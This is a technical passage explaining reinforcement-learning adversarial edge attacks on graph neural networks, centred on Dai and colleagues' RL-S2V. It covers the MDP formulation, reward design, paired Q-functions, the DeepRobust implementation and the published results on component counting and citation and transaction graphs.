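The sequence in an edge attack is only a way to search, and the problem itself does not require one. Wan and colleagues write the same kind of attack as a single maximisation over all the graphs the attacker may produce. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) searches for up to $m$ additions or deletions with a projected-gradient method, which adjusts all the candidate edges together and then brings the result back within the budget. In *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) use the travelling salesperson problem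 as their example of an optimisation problem recast as an MDP, but there the answer is itself the order in which to visit the cities.

Using the graph as the state, instead of the list of past moves, removes much of the duplication. With 20 candidate flips and a budget of four, there are 116,280 sequences of four different flips, but they produce only 4,845 different graphs. Attempts that reach the same graph by different routes share a state, so what the attacker learns from one applies to the others. An exact solution may still need the reward of all 4,845 graphs, which takes as many queries as testing each graph directly. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, also change edges one at a time, to alter the target's neighbourhood as much as possible. They prove that finding the best set of such changes is NP-hard, and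 choosing the changes in sequence doesn't make it easier. Any saving has to come from estimating a flip's value without trying every continuation.

The order of flips can matter if the rules for a valid flip depend on the current graph. Dai and colleagues measure their distance limit on the original graph, so the permitted additions stay the same throughout. Order can matter under their other constraint, which compares correct labels, because they suggest ignoring an invalid change whenever the attacker proposes one. Suppose a graph has the path a–b–c and a separate edge d–e, and its label is the number of components. Adding a–c and then deleting a–b keeps the count at two. Deleting a–b first raises the count to three, so a check after every flip would reject the deletion, even though adding a–c next would have restored the label.

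Rewiring can also depend on order. In Ma and colleagues' version, a node's new edge must lead to a node two steps away in the current graph. On the path a–b–c–d, node a cannot directly replace its edge to b with one to d, which is three steps away. It can first replace that edge with one to c, which puts d two steps away, and then replace the edge to c with one to d.

### Working backwards through three flips

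Suppose an attacker can make two of three possible flips, a, b and c (the letters now stand for flips, not nodes). The correct class starts with a lead of 1.0, and the prediction changes when the lead becomes negative. The table lists every order.

| First flip | Lead after one flip | Second flip | Final lead | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | b | 0.3 | −1 |
| a | 0.6 | c | 0.4 | −1 |
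| b | 0.9 | a | 0.3 | −1 |
| b | 0.9 | c | −0.2 | +1 |
| c | 0.9 | a | 0.4 | −1 |
| c | 0.9 | b | −0.2 | +1 |

Backward induction starts at the last step, where each Q-value equals the final reward. The value of a first flip is then the better of its two continuations:

$$Q^*_1(\text{a}) = \max(-1, -1) = -1,$$
$$Q^*_1(\text{b}) = \max(-1, +1) = +1,$$
$$Q^*_1(\text{c}) = \max(-1, +1) = +1.$$

Dummy flips don't alter these values, because no single flip changes the prediction. An attacker who follows the Q-function starts with b or c, then makes the other and succeeds. A greedy edit method starts with a, which lowers the lead by 0.4 instead of 0.1, and then cannot succeed.

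Flips b and c lower the lead by 0.1 each on their own but by 1.2 together. Two added edges can interact this way when one brings the other into the target's receptive field.

In the same example, the values of the flips depend on how many flips remain. With a budget of one, all three flips have the value −1, even though the starting graph is the same.

### Rewarding every step

A single final reward gives a learner little guidance. In the three-flip example, two of the six sequences succeed, so random trials soon find one. With 20 candidate flips and only one successful pair, a random choice of two different flips would succeed once in 190 attempts on average.

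An attacker who can see confidence scores can instead reward each flip by the increase in loss it causes. Let $L_t$ be the loss just before flip $t$, and let $r_t = L_{t+1} - L_t$. Without discounting, the intermediate losses cancel in the sum:

$$(L_2 - L_1) + (L_3 - L_2) + \dots + (L_{m+1} - L_m) = L_{m+1} - L_1.$$

The initial loss $L_1$ is the same for every sequence, so the sequence with the highest total is also the one with the highest final loss. The best policy is therefore the same as when the attacker receives $L_{m+1}$ as a single reward at the end. This also holds partway through an attack, where

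$$Q^{\text{step}}_t(s_t, a) = Q^{\text{final}}_t(s_t, a) - L_t.$$

The subtracted loss is the same for every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

In the three-flip example, the drop in the lead can serve as the step reward. The reward for the first flip is then 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b or c. Adding the reward of the best second step gives Q-values of $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$ for a and $0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2$ for both b and c, so the best policy still starts with b or c.

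The earlier feedback can still mislead a learner at first. If the agent has tried each first flip once and its estimates for the second step are still 0, it estimates the value of flip a at 0.4 and of each other flip at 0.1. It finds the successful pair only if it keeps trying flips with lower estimates.

RL-S2V's predecessor, introduced in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs* (Dai, Khalil and colleagues, 2017), built solutions to standard graph problems one node at a time. It rewarded each addition by the change in the objective, so the rewards added up to the final value. For an attacker who sees only labels, such step rewards would give no feedback until a flip changed the label. They would also require a query after every flip, whereas a final reward needs one per attempt.

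The cancellation only works without a discount. With a discount factor $\gamma$, flipping b and then c earns $0.1 + 1.1\gamma$, and flipping a and then b earns $0.4 + 0.3\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 0.375, the second total is higher, so the best policy flips a first and fails. Milder discounting can also make the order of flips matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, flipping a and then b earns 0.67, and flipping b and then a earns 0.64, though both produce the same graph.

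Later attacks have still combined step rewards with discounting. The attacks in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) both inject new nodes and use the increase in loss as a reward. They measure the loss against the classifier's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label. Ju and colleagues add a bonus if the prediction has changed by the end.

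Such a bonus is useful because the changed graph with the highest loss isn't always misclassified. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the first of three classes is correct, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for one changed graph and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 for another, the first graph has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. An attacker who lowers the lead avoids this problem, since a negative lead always means a wrong prediction.

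Adding step rewards to a separate final reward can change which policy is best. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the general result for rewards built from differences in a "potential", a score that depends only on the state. If the process has a fixed length and no discounting, these rewards sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The first state is fixed but the last depends on the policy, so this sum can differ between policies.

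If an edge attack combines the ±1 reward with increases in cross-entropy loss, the loss terms can add at most $\ln(K/2)$ more to the score of a failed attack than to that of a successful one, where $K$ is the number of classes. The loss after a failed attack is at most $\ln K$, because the correct class still has the highest probability, and the loss after a successful attack is at least $\ln 2$, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half. For Cora's seven classes, the bound is 1.25, which is less than the difference of 2 between the final rewards, so a successful attack always scores higher. With 15 or more classes, a failed attack could score higher in extreme cases.

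*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a general remedy, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. The last step then subtracts the potential accumulated during the attack, which restores the original ranking of policies.

Some step rewards do not come from a potential. Sharma and colleagues reward each edge change by how much it distorts the target's neighbourhood compared with the graph just before the change. These rewards need not add up to the overall distortion. For example, if distortion is measured as the share of neighbours that differ, adding a neighbour and then removing it earns two rewards but leaves the graph as it was.

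### One process per instance or one policy for many

Each instance is its own MDP, because the starting graph, the target node and the rewards differ. An attacker can solve each one separately. Darvariu and colleagues discuss planning methods for cases where the result on one graph matters more than a general model. One such method, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates many sequences of moves from the current graph and favours the moves that led to high rewards. It could suit edge attacks because the attacker knows exactly how each flip changes the graph. However, scoring each new final graph takes a query, and the search starts again for the next instance.

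Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem by itself. *PEANUT* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work on node injection for repeating a computationally intensive optimisation or reinforcement-learning run for every target graph.

Dai and colleagues instead train one Q-function, with parameters $\theta$, on $N$ instances together. In simplified form, training looks for

$$\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(\tilde G_i(\theta), c_i\big),$$

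where $\tilde G_i(\theta)$ is the final graph when the attacker follows the Q-function on instance $i$. In whole-graph classification the instances are different graphs. In node classification they are different target nodes in the same graph.

A shared Q-function can't just memorise that b is a good first flip, because the next instance may have no such pair of nodes. It has to score flips by properties that recur across instances, such as the features and surroundings of the two nodes. This can reduce accuracy. If two instances match on these properties but need different flips, a policy that always makes the same choice will fail on at least one of them, whereas separate solutions could succeed on both.

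The benefit is that the attacker does most of the computation once, during training. Dai, Khalil and colleagues compare this to a delivery company that plans routes in the same city every day and can plan faster by training in advance. Sharma and colleagues train their attacker once per dataset. Training took up to three hours on PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes. Each edge change then takes one pass through the trained model, and the same parameters work for every budget.

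A shared Q-function also suits the restricted black-box setting, where the attacker gets no rewards for the graphs it must attack. The function's scores may be wrong if the new graphs differ too much from the training graphs, or if the target classifier changes.

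## Q-learning over pairs of nodes

A Q-function shared across many instances must still score every possible flip in each one. On Cora, that means computing 3.67 million scores before each flip. Dai and colleagues considered this too much computation for large graphs, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge one after the other.

### Splitting each flip in two

RL-S2V uses two linked Q-functions. The first, $Q^1(s_t, u)$, scores node $u$ as the first endpoint of flip $t$. Once the attacker has chosen $u$, the second, $Q^2(s_t, u, v)$, scores node $v$ as its partner:

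$$Q^1(s_t, u) = \max_v Q^2(s_t, u, v),$$
$$Q^2(s_t, u, v) = r(s_t, (u, v)) + \max_{u'} Q^1(s_{t+1}, u').$$

The value of a first endpoint is the value of the best flip that includes it. The value of a complete flip, $Q^2$, is its reward plus the value of the best first endpoint in the changed graph, $s_{t+1}$. The reward is 0 for every flip before the last. No flip follows the last one, so its $Q^2$ equals the final reward.

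Equation 10 in the paper misprints $s_{t+1}$ as $s_t$ in the last term. Equation 11 writes out the same relation step by step and has the next state. With $s_t$, the right-hand side would not depend on the chosen pair, so every flip before the last would have the same value.

If both functions are exact, the split loses nothing:

$$\max_u Q^1(s_t, u) = \max_u \max_v Q^2(s_t, u, v) = \max_{(u,v)} Q^2(s_t, u, v).$$

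The table shows this for a graph with four nodes and made-up values for its six possible flips. Each flip appears twice because either node can come first.

| First endpoint | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | $Q^1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | – | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Node 2 | 0.2 | – | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Node 3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Node 4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

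The attacker first picks node 2 or node 3, which tie, and then picks the other. Flipping the edge between them has the highest value, 0.9.

With $n$ nodes, an attacker that chooses the two endpoints one at a time needs $n$ scores for the first and $n - 1$ for the second, or $2n - 1$ in total. Scoring every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. Choosing the endpoints separately takes seven scores instead of six in the four-node graph, but it takes fewer than scoring every pair once a graph has five or more nodes. A graph with 50 nodes needs 99 scores instead of 1,225, and Cora needs 5,415 instead of 3.67 million.

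The split matters even more in training, because every Bellman target contains a maximum over the next choices. For a batch of 64 past flips on Cora, it reduces the number of evaluations per update from the roughly 235 million that scoring all pairs would take to about 347,000.

### A method from combinatorial optimisation

RL-S2V builds on S2V-DQN, the 2017 system by Dai, Khalil and colleagues that constructs solutions one node at a time. One of its test problems was minimum vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. A hand-written greedy algorithm might keep adding the node with the most uncovered edges, but S2V-DQN learns its own rule for choosing nodes. At each step, it marks nodes already in the set with 1 and the rest with 0, scores the rest with a Q-function and adds the highest-scoring one.

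On a network of 960 news sites and blogs, the learned rule found a cover of 474 nodes, one more than the minimum. A standard approximation algorithm found a cover of 666 nodes, and a stronger variant that Dai, Khalil and colleagues designed for the comparison found one of 578. After training on one family of random graphs with 50 to 100 nodes, the rule found covers for graphs with 1,000 to 1,200 nodes that were on average only 0.6% larger than the best known.

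The learned rules did not always work so well on larger graphs. In one version of set covering, which aims to cover all items with as few sets as possible, a rule trained on graphs with 15 to 20 nodes used three times as many sets as necessary on the largest graphs. Training on graphs with 40 to 50 nodes cut the excess to 8%. *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero* (2019) tried to improve this generalisation by replacing Q-learning with a method based on the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

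According to the survey *Learning Combinatorial Optimization on Graphs* (2020), S2V-DQN remained a standard point of comparison. Researchers still adapt it to new problems. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Minimum Zero-Forcing Sets* (2026) uses it to find small sets of nodes from which a colour spreads to the whole graph under a colouring rule.

Darvariu and colleagues find that reinforcement learning still does worse than specialised solvers on classic problems such as the travelling salesperson problem, but can beat general-purpose search on problems without a good solver. Edge attacks fall somewhere between these two kinds of problem, because the exact verifiers described earlier can find an attack or prove that none exists, but they need the classifier's parameters, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

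Attacking edges required some changes to S2V-DQN. Each of its actions selects a single node, so it does not need a second Q-function. It also never removes a node from the solution, whereas an edge attacker can undo a flip.

### From a graph to two scores

Both Q-functions need a representation of the nodes and the graph that works for any number of nodes. RL-S2V computes it with structure2vec, a GNN that the attacker runs separately from the target classifier. The attacker therefore needs to know the graph and its node features, but not the classifier's parameters.

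Structure2vec starts with a zero vector for every node and updates all nodes together for $K$ rounds:

$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \text{relu}\Big(W_3\, x(v) + W_4 \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\Big), \qquad \mu_v^{(0)} = 0.$$

Here $x(v)$ holds the features of node $v$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_3$ and $W_4$ are learned. Unlike a GCN, structure2vec does not weight neighbours by their degree.

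Take the path a–b–c again, with features 0, 0 and 3, and let $W_3 = 1$ and $W_4 = 0.5$. The first round gives the values 0, 0 and 3, because every neighbour's vector was still zero. The second round gives 0, 1.5 and 3. If the attacker adds the edge a–c and runs structure2vec again, the second round gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, so nodes a and b now have the same value.

The first round uses only a node's own features, so $K$ rounds carry features $K - 1$ steps. With $K = 1$, the formula doesn't use edges to compute a node's vector. Dai and colleagues tried values of $K$ from 1 to 5.

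The attacker also needs a vector for the whole state. When attacking a whole-graph classifier, RL-S2V adds up all the node vectors. When attacking the prediction for a node $c$, it adds up the vectors of the nodes within $b$ steps of $c$ and attaches the vector of $c$ itself:

$$\mu(s_t) = \Big[\sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}_{\hat G_t}(c,\, b)} \mu_v,\; \mu_c\Big].$$

The distances come from the current graph, so an added edge can bring new nodes into the sum.

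Two small networks then turn these vectors into scores:

$$Q^1(s_t, u) = W_1\, \sigma\big(W_2^\top [\mu_u, \mu(s_t)]\big),$$
$$Q^2(s_t, u, v) = W_1'\, \sigma\big(W_2'^\top [\mu_u, \mu_v, \mu(s_t)]\big).$$

Square brackets denote concatenation of vectors, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The second Q-function has its own weights throughout, including those in structure2vec. Each choice of endpoint therefore takes one pass over the nodes and edges to compute the vectors, and one score per candidate. Scoring all pairs would also require computing the vectors, so choosing the endpoints separately saves time only in the scoring.

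### Training the two functions

In each training attempt, the attacker makes $m$ flips on one instance and receives the reward at the end. For each flip, it chooses a first endpoint and then a second, picking some endpoints at random to explore.

Each flip provides one training example for each function. The Bellman equations give the targets

$$y^1 = \max_v \bar Q^2(s_t, u, v), \qquad y^2 = \begin{cases} \max_{u'} \bar Q^1(s_{t+1}, u') & \text{if } t < m, \\ r(\tilde G, c) & \text{if } t = m, \end{cases}$$

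and training reduces the squared differences $(y^1 - Q^1(s_t, u))^2$ and $(y^2 - Q^2(s_t, u, v))^2$. The bars mark older copies of the two functions. If the targets came from the latest version, each update would also shift the values the network was trying to match.

Dai and colleagues don't report the exploration rate, replay settings or schedule for updating the older copies of the Q-function in their RL-S2V paper, but they released their training code. Dai, Khalil and colleagues describe many of these settings for the earlier S2V-DQN in their paper's appendix. They started with entirely random actions and steadily lowered the random share to 5%. They used node vectors of 64 numbers, drew batches of 64 or 128 past steps from a replay buffer, and computed targets with an older copy of the Q-function. They also trained on small graphs first and started training on larger graphs from the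 resulting model.

Splitting each flip into two choices of node lengthens the delay before the reward. An attack with three flips involves six choices, and only the last leads directly to a reward. If each update looks one choice ahead, information about the reward has to pass back through five more estimates before it reaches the first choice.

S2V-DQN can shorten this path with $n$-step targets, which add up the rewards from the next $n$ choices before relying on an estimate. It used values of $n$ from 1 to 5, depending on the problem. For an edge attack, a longer target brings the final reward to early choices sooner, but it also includes the effects of later mistakes. In the three-flip example, flip b succeeds if c follows. If the attacker tries b and then happens to pick a, an $n$-step target that reaches the end gives b the value −1, although its true value is +1. A one-step target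 avoids this error because it assumes the best next choice, but it depends on an estimate that may still be poor.

Dai and colleagues also tried advantage actor-critic in preliminary experiments and found Q-learning more stable. An actor-critic method trains a policy directly, with a second network that estimates how good the current state is. Dai and colleagues gave no figures for the comparison, so it is weak evidence of how a carefully tuned actor-critic attacker would perform.

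Q-learning can reuse old attempts, which may be an advantage over policy-gradient methods, the family that includes actor-critic. Those methods normally need new attempts after each update because they learn from the current policy's choices. Each new attempt requires at least one query to the target classifier, so reusing attempts is valuable to a black-box attacker.

### One pair of functions for every step

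The exact solution has $2m$ Q-functions, two for each flip, because a flip's value depends on how many flips remain. Dai and colleagues report that one pair shared across all steps is typically enough. This saves parameters and lets every step help train the same two networks. However, the state does not include the number of flips left, so the shared functions cannot directly account for it.

This may do little harm with the ±1 reward. Suppose the shared function learns the average of a flip's exact values, weighting each number of remaining flips equally. If a flip can succeed with one flip left, it can also succeed with two, because the attacker can use the extra flip on a dummy edge. The flip with the highest average is therefore a correct choice whenever success is possible.

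Rewards based on confidence scores don't have this protection. In the three-flip example, if the reward is the drop in the lead, flip a is worth 0.4 with one flip left and 0.7 with two left. Flip b is worth 0.1 with one left and 1.2 with two left. The averages are 0.55 for a and 0.65 for b, so a shared function assigns b the higher value. If the lead is 0.3 and only one flip remains, the attacker would choose b and fail, although a would succeed.

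This mistake can only occur if the networks receive the same or similar graphs with different numbers of flips left. That can happen when the attacker undoes a flip, when one graph after two flips resembles another after one, or when training mixes several budgets. A simple fix would be to give the networks the number of remaining flips as an extra input. With a budget of one flip, there is only one pair of functions to learn.

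### Choosing an endpoint without its partner

Computing the exact $Q^1$ requires checking every possible partner. The learned version predicts how good the best partner will be from only the vector of one node and a summary of the state. Information about a particular distant partner may be lost in the sum.

A bad first node limits how good the flip can be. In the four-node table, if the network estimates the value of both node 2 and node 3 at 0.4 instead of 0.9 and gets the others right, the attacker starts with node 4, whose best flip is worth only 0.5. If the network underestimated only node 2, the attacker would still find the best flip by starting with node 3. The first choice therefore rules out a good flip only if the network ranks both of the flip's endpoints too low.

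An attacker could guard against such errors by trying several first endpoints. On Cora, scoring all partners for the ten best candidates would take 29,778 scores in total, less than 1% of the number needed to score all pairs.

The maximum in the training target can cause another error because it tends to select overestimates. Suppose every partner of a node in Cora has a true value of −1, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 2,707 estimates would then average about −0.65. Errors within one network are rarely independent, so the real effect may be smaller. The first Q-function is still trained on these inflated values, and the error spreads to the values of earlier flips. A three-flip attack has five such maxima in a row with the split and two without it.

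The second Q-function also cannot distinguish some pairs of nodes. Suppose a graph consists of two separate triangles, all its nodes have the same features, and the classifier counts components. Every node has two neighbours, so structure2vec gives all six the same vector. Deleting an edge within a triangle is a valid attack because it leaves two components, while adding an edge between the triangles is invalid because it leaves one. The published formula gives both flips the same score, because its inputs do not show whether the two nodes already share an edge or how far apart they are.

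Marking nodes, as S2V-DQN does, could solve this problem. If the attacker marked the first endpoint before running structure2vec to choose the second, the nodes in the first endpoint's triangle would get different vectors from those in the other triangle.

### The released code and DeepRobust

Dai and colleagues released their code and data, with separate programs for attacking whole-graph and node classifiers. They also released trained target classifiers, so others can attack the same models as in the paper. The setup instructions use a Python 2.7 build of PyTorch 0.3.1, a version of the machine-learning library from around 2018.

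A later version is included in DeepRobust, a PyTorch library of attacks and defences for images and graphs (*DeepRobust*, 2020). According to the library's documentation, its developers adapted the original code for the Q-network, the replay memory and the environment, which applies the attacker's choices and calculates rewards.

DeepRobust's node-attack environment follows the two-step scheme. It stores the first node it receives, changes the graph when it receives the second, and ends the attack after $2m$ choices. It runs the classifier only at the end, then returns a reward of either ±1 or the classifier's loss. It can attack many target nodes in parallel, and it saves memory by storing a list of changes for each target instead of a copy of the graph.

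This environment only deletes edges. It adds −1 to the corresponding entries of the adjacency matrix, which turns a 1 into a 0. It doesn't check that the edge exists, so choosing an unconnected pair would produce an entry of −1, which is not a valid edge flip.

During random exploration, the environment draws endpoints from user-supplied lists. If these lists contain each node's direct neighbours, the first endpoint is a neighbour of the target and the second is a neighbour of the first. The pair is then an existing edge within two steps of the target, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments on citation networks.

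Unlike a repeated flip in the paper's MDP, a second choice of the same pair has no effect, so it cannot restore a deleted edge. Choosing the same node as both endpoints also changes nothing. An attacker with flips to spare can use either choice in place of a dummy edge.

The default budget is one deletion, so the attacker has no later flips to plan for. The first Q-function only has to predict the best reward available at a node, and the second only has to predict the reward for deleting a given edge. A test with the default settings can therefore show whether the attacker has learned to recognise vulnerable edges, but not whether it can plan a sequence of flips.

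After each attack, the environment records the classifier's predictions for all the target nodes, not just the one under attack. A helper function can then find extra successes, where a deletion meant for one node left another misclassified. The function does not check what the classifier predicted before the deletion, so it also counts nodes that were already misclassified unless the user excludes them.

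DeepRobust extends the same code to node injection, the subject of *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. In DeepRobust's version, each action consists of an injected node, a node to connect it to and a label for the injected node. The environment adds edges instead of deleting them. Because this is a poisoning attack, it also retrains the classifier after every complete action to calculate the reward, which takes far more computation than a single query.

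## What the first learned edge attack achieved

Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V on two kinds of target classifier, one that counted a graph's connected components and a GCN that labelled individual nodes. They compared it with three other attacks. Random sampling makes an arbitrary valid flip. A gradient method, which needs white-box access, flips the edge with the largest gradient. A genetic search keeps a population of 100 changed graphs and scores each by the classifier's loss. Over ten rounds, it combines flips from the best graphs and changes an endpoint of some flips. The genetic search needs confidence scores, whereas RL-S2V used only predicted labels in these tests.

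### Counting components

The whole-graph test used 15,000 random graphs, split equally between those with one, two and three components. The dataset had three versions, with graphs of 15–20, 40–50 and 90–100 nodes. The target classifier was a structure2vec network with two to five rounds of updates. RL-S2V uses the same kind of GNN to compute its own node vectors. Since a program can count components exactly, the attackers could discard any flip that changed the correct answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,500 test graphs for the networks with two and five rounds.

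| Attack | 15–20 nodes, 2 rounds | 15–20 nodes, 5 rounds | 40–50 nodes, 2 rounds | 40–50 nodes, 5 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 2 rounds | 90–100 nodes, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.20 | 99.07 | 92.60 | 97.93 | 94.60 | 98.20 |
| Random flips | 78.73 | 97.67 | 73.60 | 85.73 | 74.47 | 82.80 |
| Gradient method | 69.47 | 97.67 | 73.93 | 75.47 | 72.00 | 68.07 |
| RL-S2V | 42.93 | 91.27 | 61.00 | 49.47 | 66.07 | 64.67 |
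| Genetic search | 39.87 | 85.87 | 59.53 | 42.48 | 65.47 | 61.13 |

On graphs of 40–50 nodes, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of the five-round classifier from 97.93% to 49.47%, fooling it on about half of the graphs it had originally got right. Random guessing among three equally common answers would give 33% accuracy.

The genetic search beat RL-S2V in all 12 combinations of graph size and number of rounds, by 0.6 to 7.0 points. It had more information than RL-S2V, and its settings allowed roughly 1,000 queries for each graph. RL-S2V beat the gradient method in all 12 combinations. In three of them, the gradient method did no better than random flips, even though it had full access to the classifier. Dai and colleagues suspect this is because the readout passes the gradient back to every node, which makes most pairs of nodes look about equally promising.

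In 11 of the 12 combinations, RL-S2V achieved at least 85% of the genetic search's drop in accuracy. The exception was the five-round classifier on the smallest graphs, where RL-S2V lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and the genetic search by 13.2, so RL-S2V achieved 59% of the drop. Random flips lowered accuracy there by only 1.4 points, so an attacker that learns by trial and error would rarely have found a successful change, which may explain the weaker result.

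Extra rounds made the classifier more robust on the smallest graphs but less robust on graphs of 40–50 nodes. On these larger graphs, the five-round version was more accurate than the two-round version before the attack but less accurate after it, so high accuracy on ordinary test graphs did not reliably indicate robustness.

### The number of flips

Dai and colleagues don't state the budget for the component-counting test, but it was probably one flip. They illustrate three successful attacks by RL-S2V, each of which adds a single edge. When Wan and colleagues repeated the test on the smallest graphs, they allowed one flip to match the original settings, and RL-S2V performed about as well as in the 2018 paper.

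If so, an attacker could test every possible flip in the smallest graphs, those with 15–20 nodes, using far fewer queries than the genetic search was allowed, because such graphs have only 105 to 190 possible flips. Graphs of 40–50 nodes have 780 to 1,225, which is about the number of queries the genetic search was allowed. Only the largest graphs, with 4,005 to 4,950 possible flips, clearly exceeded that limit.

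The random attack looks weak in the table partly because, according to Wan and colleagues, the published figures come from querying the classifier with only one randomly changed graph. On graphs of 40–50 nodes with five rounds, that one attempt fooled the classifier on about 12% of the graphs it had classified correctly, while the genetic search fooled it on 57%. If only that 57% are vulnerable, roughly one random flip in five works on a vulnerable graph. Ten attempts on such a graph would succeed more than 90% of the time if every vulnerable graph had the same share of successful flips. The share must vary, but Wan and colleagues found that random flips were a strong attack once they allowed more queries.

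### What the component counter had learned

The three pictured attacks fooled a classifier with four rounds of updates. In one, adding an edge to a connected graph made the classifier predict two components instead of one, although adding an edge can never increase the number of components. In the other two, the attacker joined two nodes that were four steps apart in the same component, and the classifier predicted one component instead of two and two instead of three. Dai and colleagues concluded that the classifier used information from four steps away inefficiently, despite its four rounds of updates.

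But distance can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues report that every node in these graphs had the same feature, the number 1. Structure2vec therefore gives the same output for a ring of six nodes and for two separate triangles, because both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each. The ring has one component and the triangles have two, so the classifier must be wrong about one of them, however many rounds it uses.

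A classifier that scores 98% without being able to count components must rely on other clues in the random graphs, possibly the number of edges. A single 45-node component has 990 pairs of nodes that an edge could join, while three 15-node components have a total of 315. If the generator joins pairs within a component with the same probability in both cases, the connected graph will have about three times as many edges.

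The flips that Wan and colleagues found with their own attack support the same conclusion. Most added an edge, and many created rings, which were rare in the original graphs. They suggest that the classifier had seen few such structures in training. Dai and colleagues present attacks partly as a way to diagnose classifiers, and this test is a good example because the ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

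### Deleting one edge near a node

The node-level test used a GCN on four datasets. Three were the citation networks Cora, Citeseer (3,327 papers) and PubMed. The fourth, Finance, covered one day of transactions at an online retailer, with about 2.4 million nodes (buyers, sellers and credit cards) and 8.1 million edges. The task on Finance was to classify transactions as normal or abnormal.

The attacker could delete one edge within two hops of the target. Dai and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search, which tries every permitted deletion to find the lowest accuracy any attack could reach under this rule. The table gives the GCN's percentage accuracy on 1,000 test nodes for each citation network and 812 test cases for Finance.

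| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.60 | 81.00 | 79.90 | 88.67 |
| Random deletion | 67.60 | 78.50 | 79.00 | 87.44 |
| Gradient method | 63.00 | 71.30 | 72.40 | 86.33 |
| Genetic search | 63.70 | 71.20 | 72.30 | 85.96 |
| RL-S2V | 62.70 | 71.20 | 72.80 | 85.43 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.50 | 70.70 | 71.80 | 85.22 |

RL-S2V achieved 98% of the possible drop on Citeseer, 95% on Cora, 88% on PubMed and 94% on Finance. The gradient method was nearly as good on Citeseer and Cora and slightly better on PubMed. On Cora, the two differed by one node in 1,000. RL-S2V had a clearer lead on Finance, where the gradient method achieved 68%, but the difference was only about seven transactions.

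The gradient method did much better here than in the component-counting test. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a readout, which means that a node's prediction depends on its own vector and the gradient is no longer spread over the whole graph.

In this test, an attacker who can query the classifier about the target has little reason to train a policy. If a node has four neighbours with four edges each, there are at most 16 edges to try, each taking one query. Exhaustive search needs only predicted labels and always finds a successful deletion if one exists. Well-connected nodes would take more queries, but the search remains small for most papers in a sparse citation network.

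Dai and colleagues think these attacks very likely left the correct labels unchanged, because each changed only one edge, close to the target, and no features. Two of the gradient method's deletions show why this is hard to judge. One deletion cut the target off from a neighbour of its own class but left it with others, and Dai and colleagues call the GCN over-sensitive. The other removed an edge to a neighbour of a different class, but that neighbour connected the target to a large group of nodes in the target's class, so they consider the GCN's mistake reasonable. Both kinds of change count equally in the accuracy figures.

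Gosch and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because adding even one edge to their artificial graphs sometimes changed the correct label, though this doesn't directly apply to deleting edges in Cora. Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion to limit the risk of changing the correct label, and they report that two would have lowered accuracy to 60% or less.

### Attacking without queries

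Dai and colleagues also tested RL-S2V in the restricted black-box setting, which rules out exhaustive and genetic search. They trained it on the first set of test graphs and then applied it to 150 new ones, without further access to the classifier.

The policy worked about as well on the new graphs. With 40–50 nodes and five rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.67% to 44.67%, compared with 87.33% under random flips. Accuracy under RL-S2V was lower on the new graphs than on the practice graphs in nine of the 12 combinations of graph size and number of rounds. Each of the 150 new graphs accounts for 0.67 points, so small differences mean little, but nothing suggests that the policy merely memorised the practice graphs. Dai and colleagues infer that the classifier's mistakes follow a consistent pattern.

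The attack transferred less completely in node classification. The next table gives accuracy on 500 new target nodes for each citation network and 800 new cases for Finance. The last column is RL-S2V's drop in accuracy divided by the drop under exhaustive search, which did query the classifier and is included only as a limit.

| Dataset | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Exhaustive search | RL-S2V's share of the possible drop |
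|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.60 | 68.00 | 66.00 | 62.60 | 66% |
| Cora | 80.20 | 78.40 | 75.00 | 70.80 | 55% |
| PubMed | 80.40 | 79.00 | 74.00 | 71.00 | 68% |
| Finance | 91.88 | 90.75 | 89.10 | 88.88 | 93% |

On Cora, a single deletion could have changed the prediction for 47 of the 401 nodes that the GCN had classified correctly. RL-S2V found a successful deletion for 26 of them, and random deletion for nine. The margin was narrower on Citeseer, where RL-S2V succeeded on 33 of a possible 50 nodes and random deletion on 23. The high share on Finance represents about 22 of 24 transactions. The counts are small, so the differences between datasets are uncertain, but RL-S2V beat random deletion on all four.

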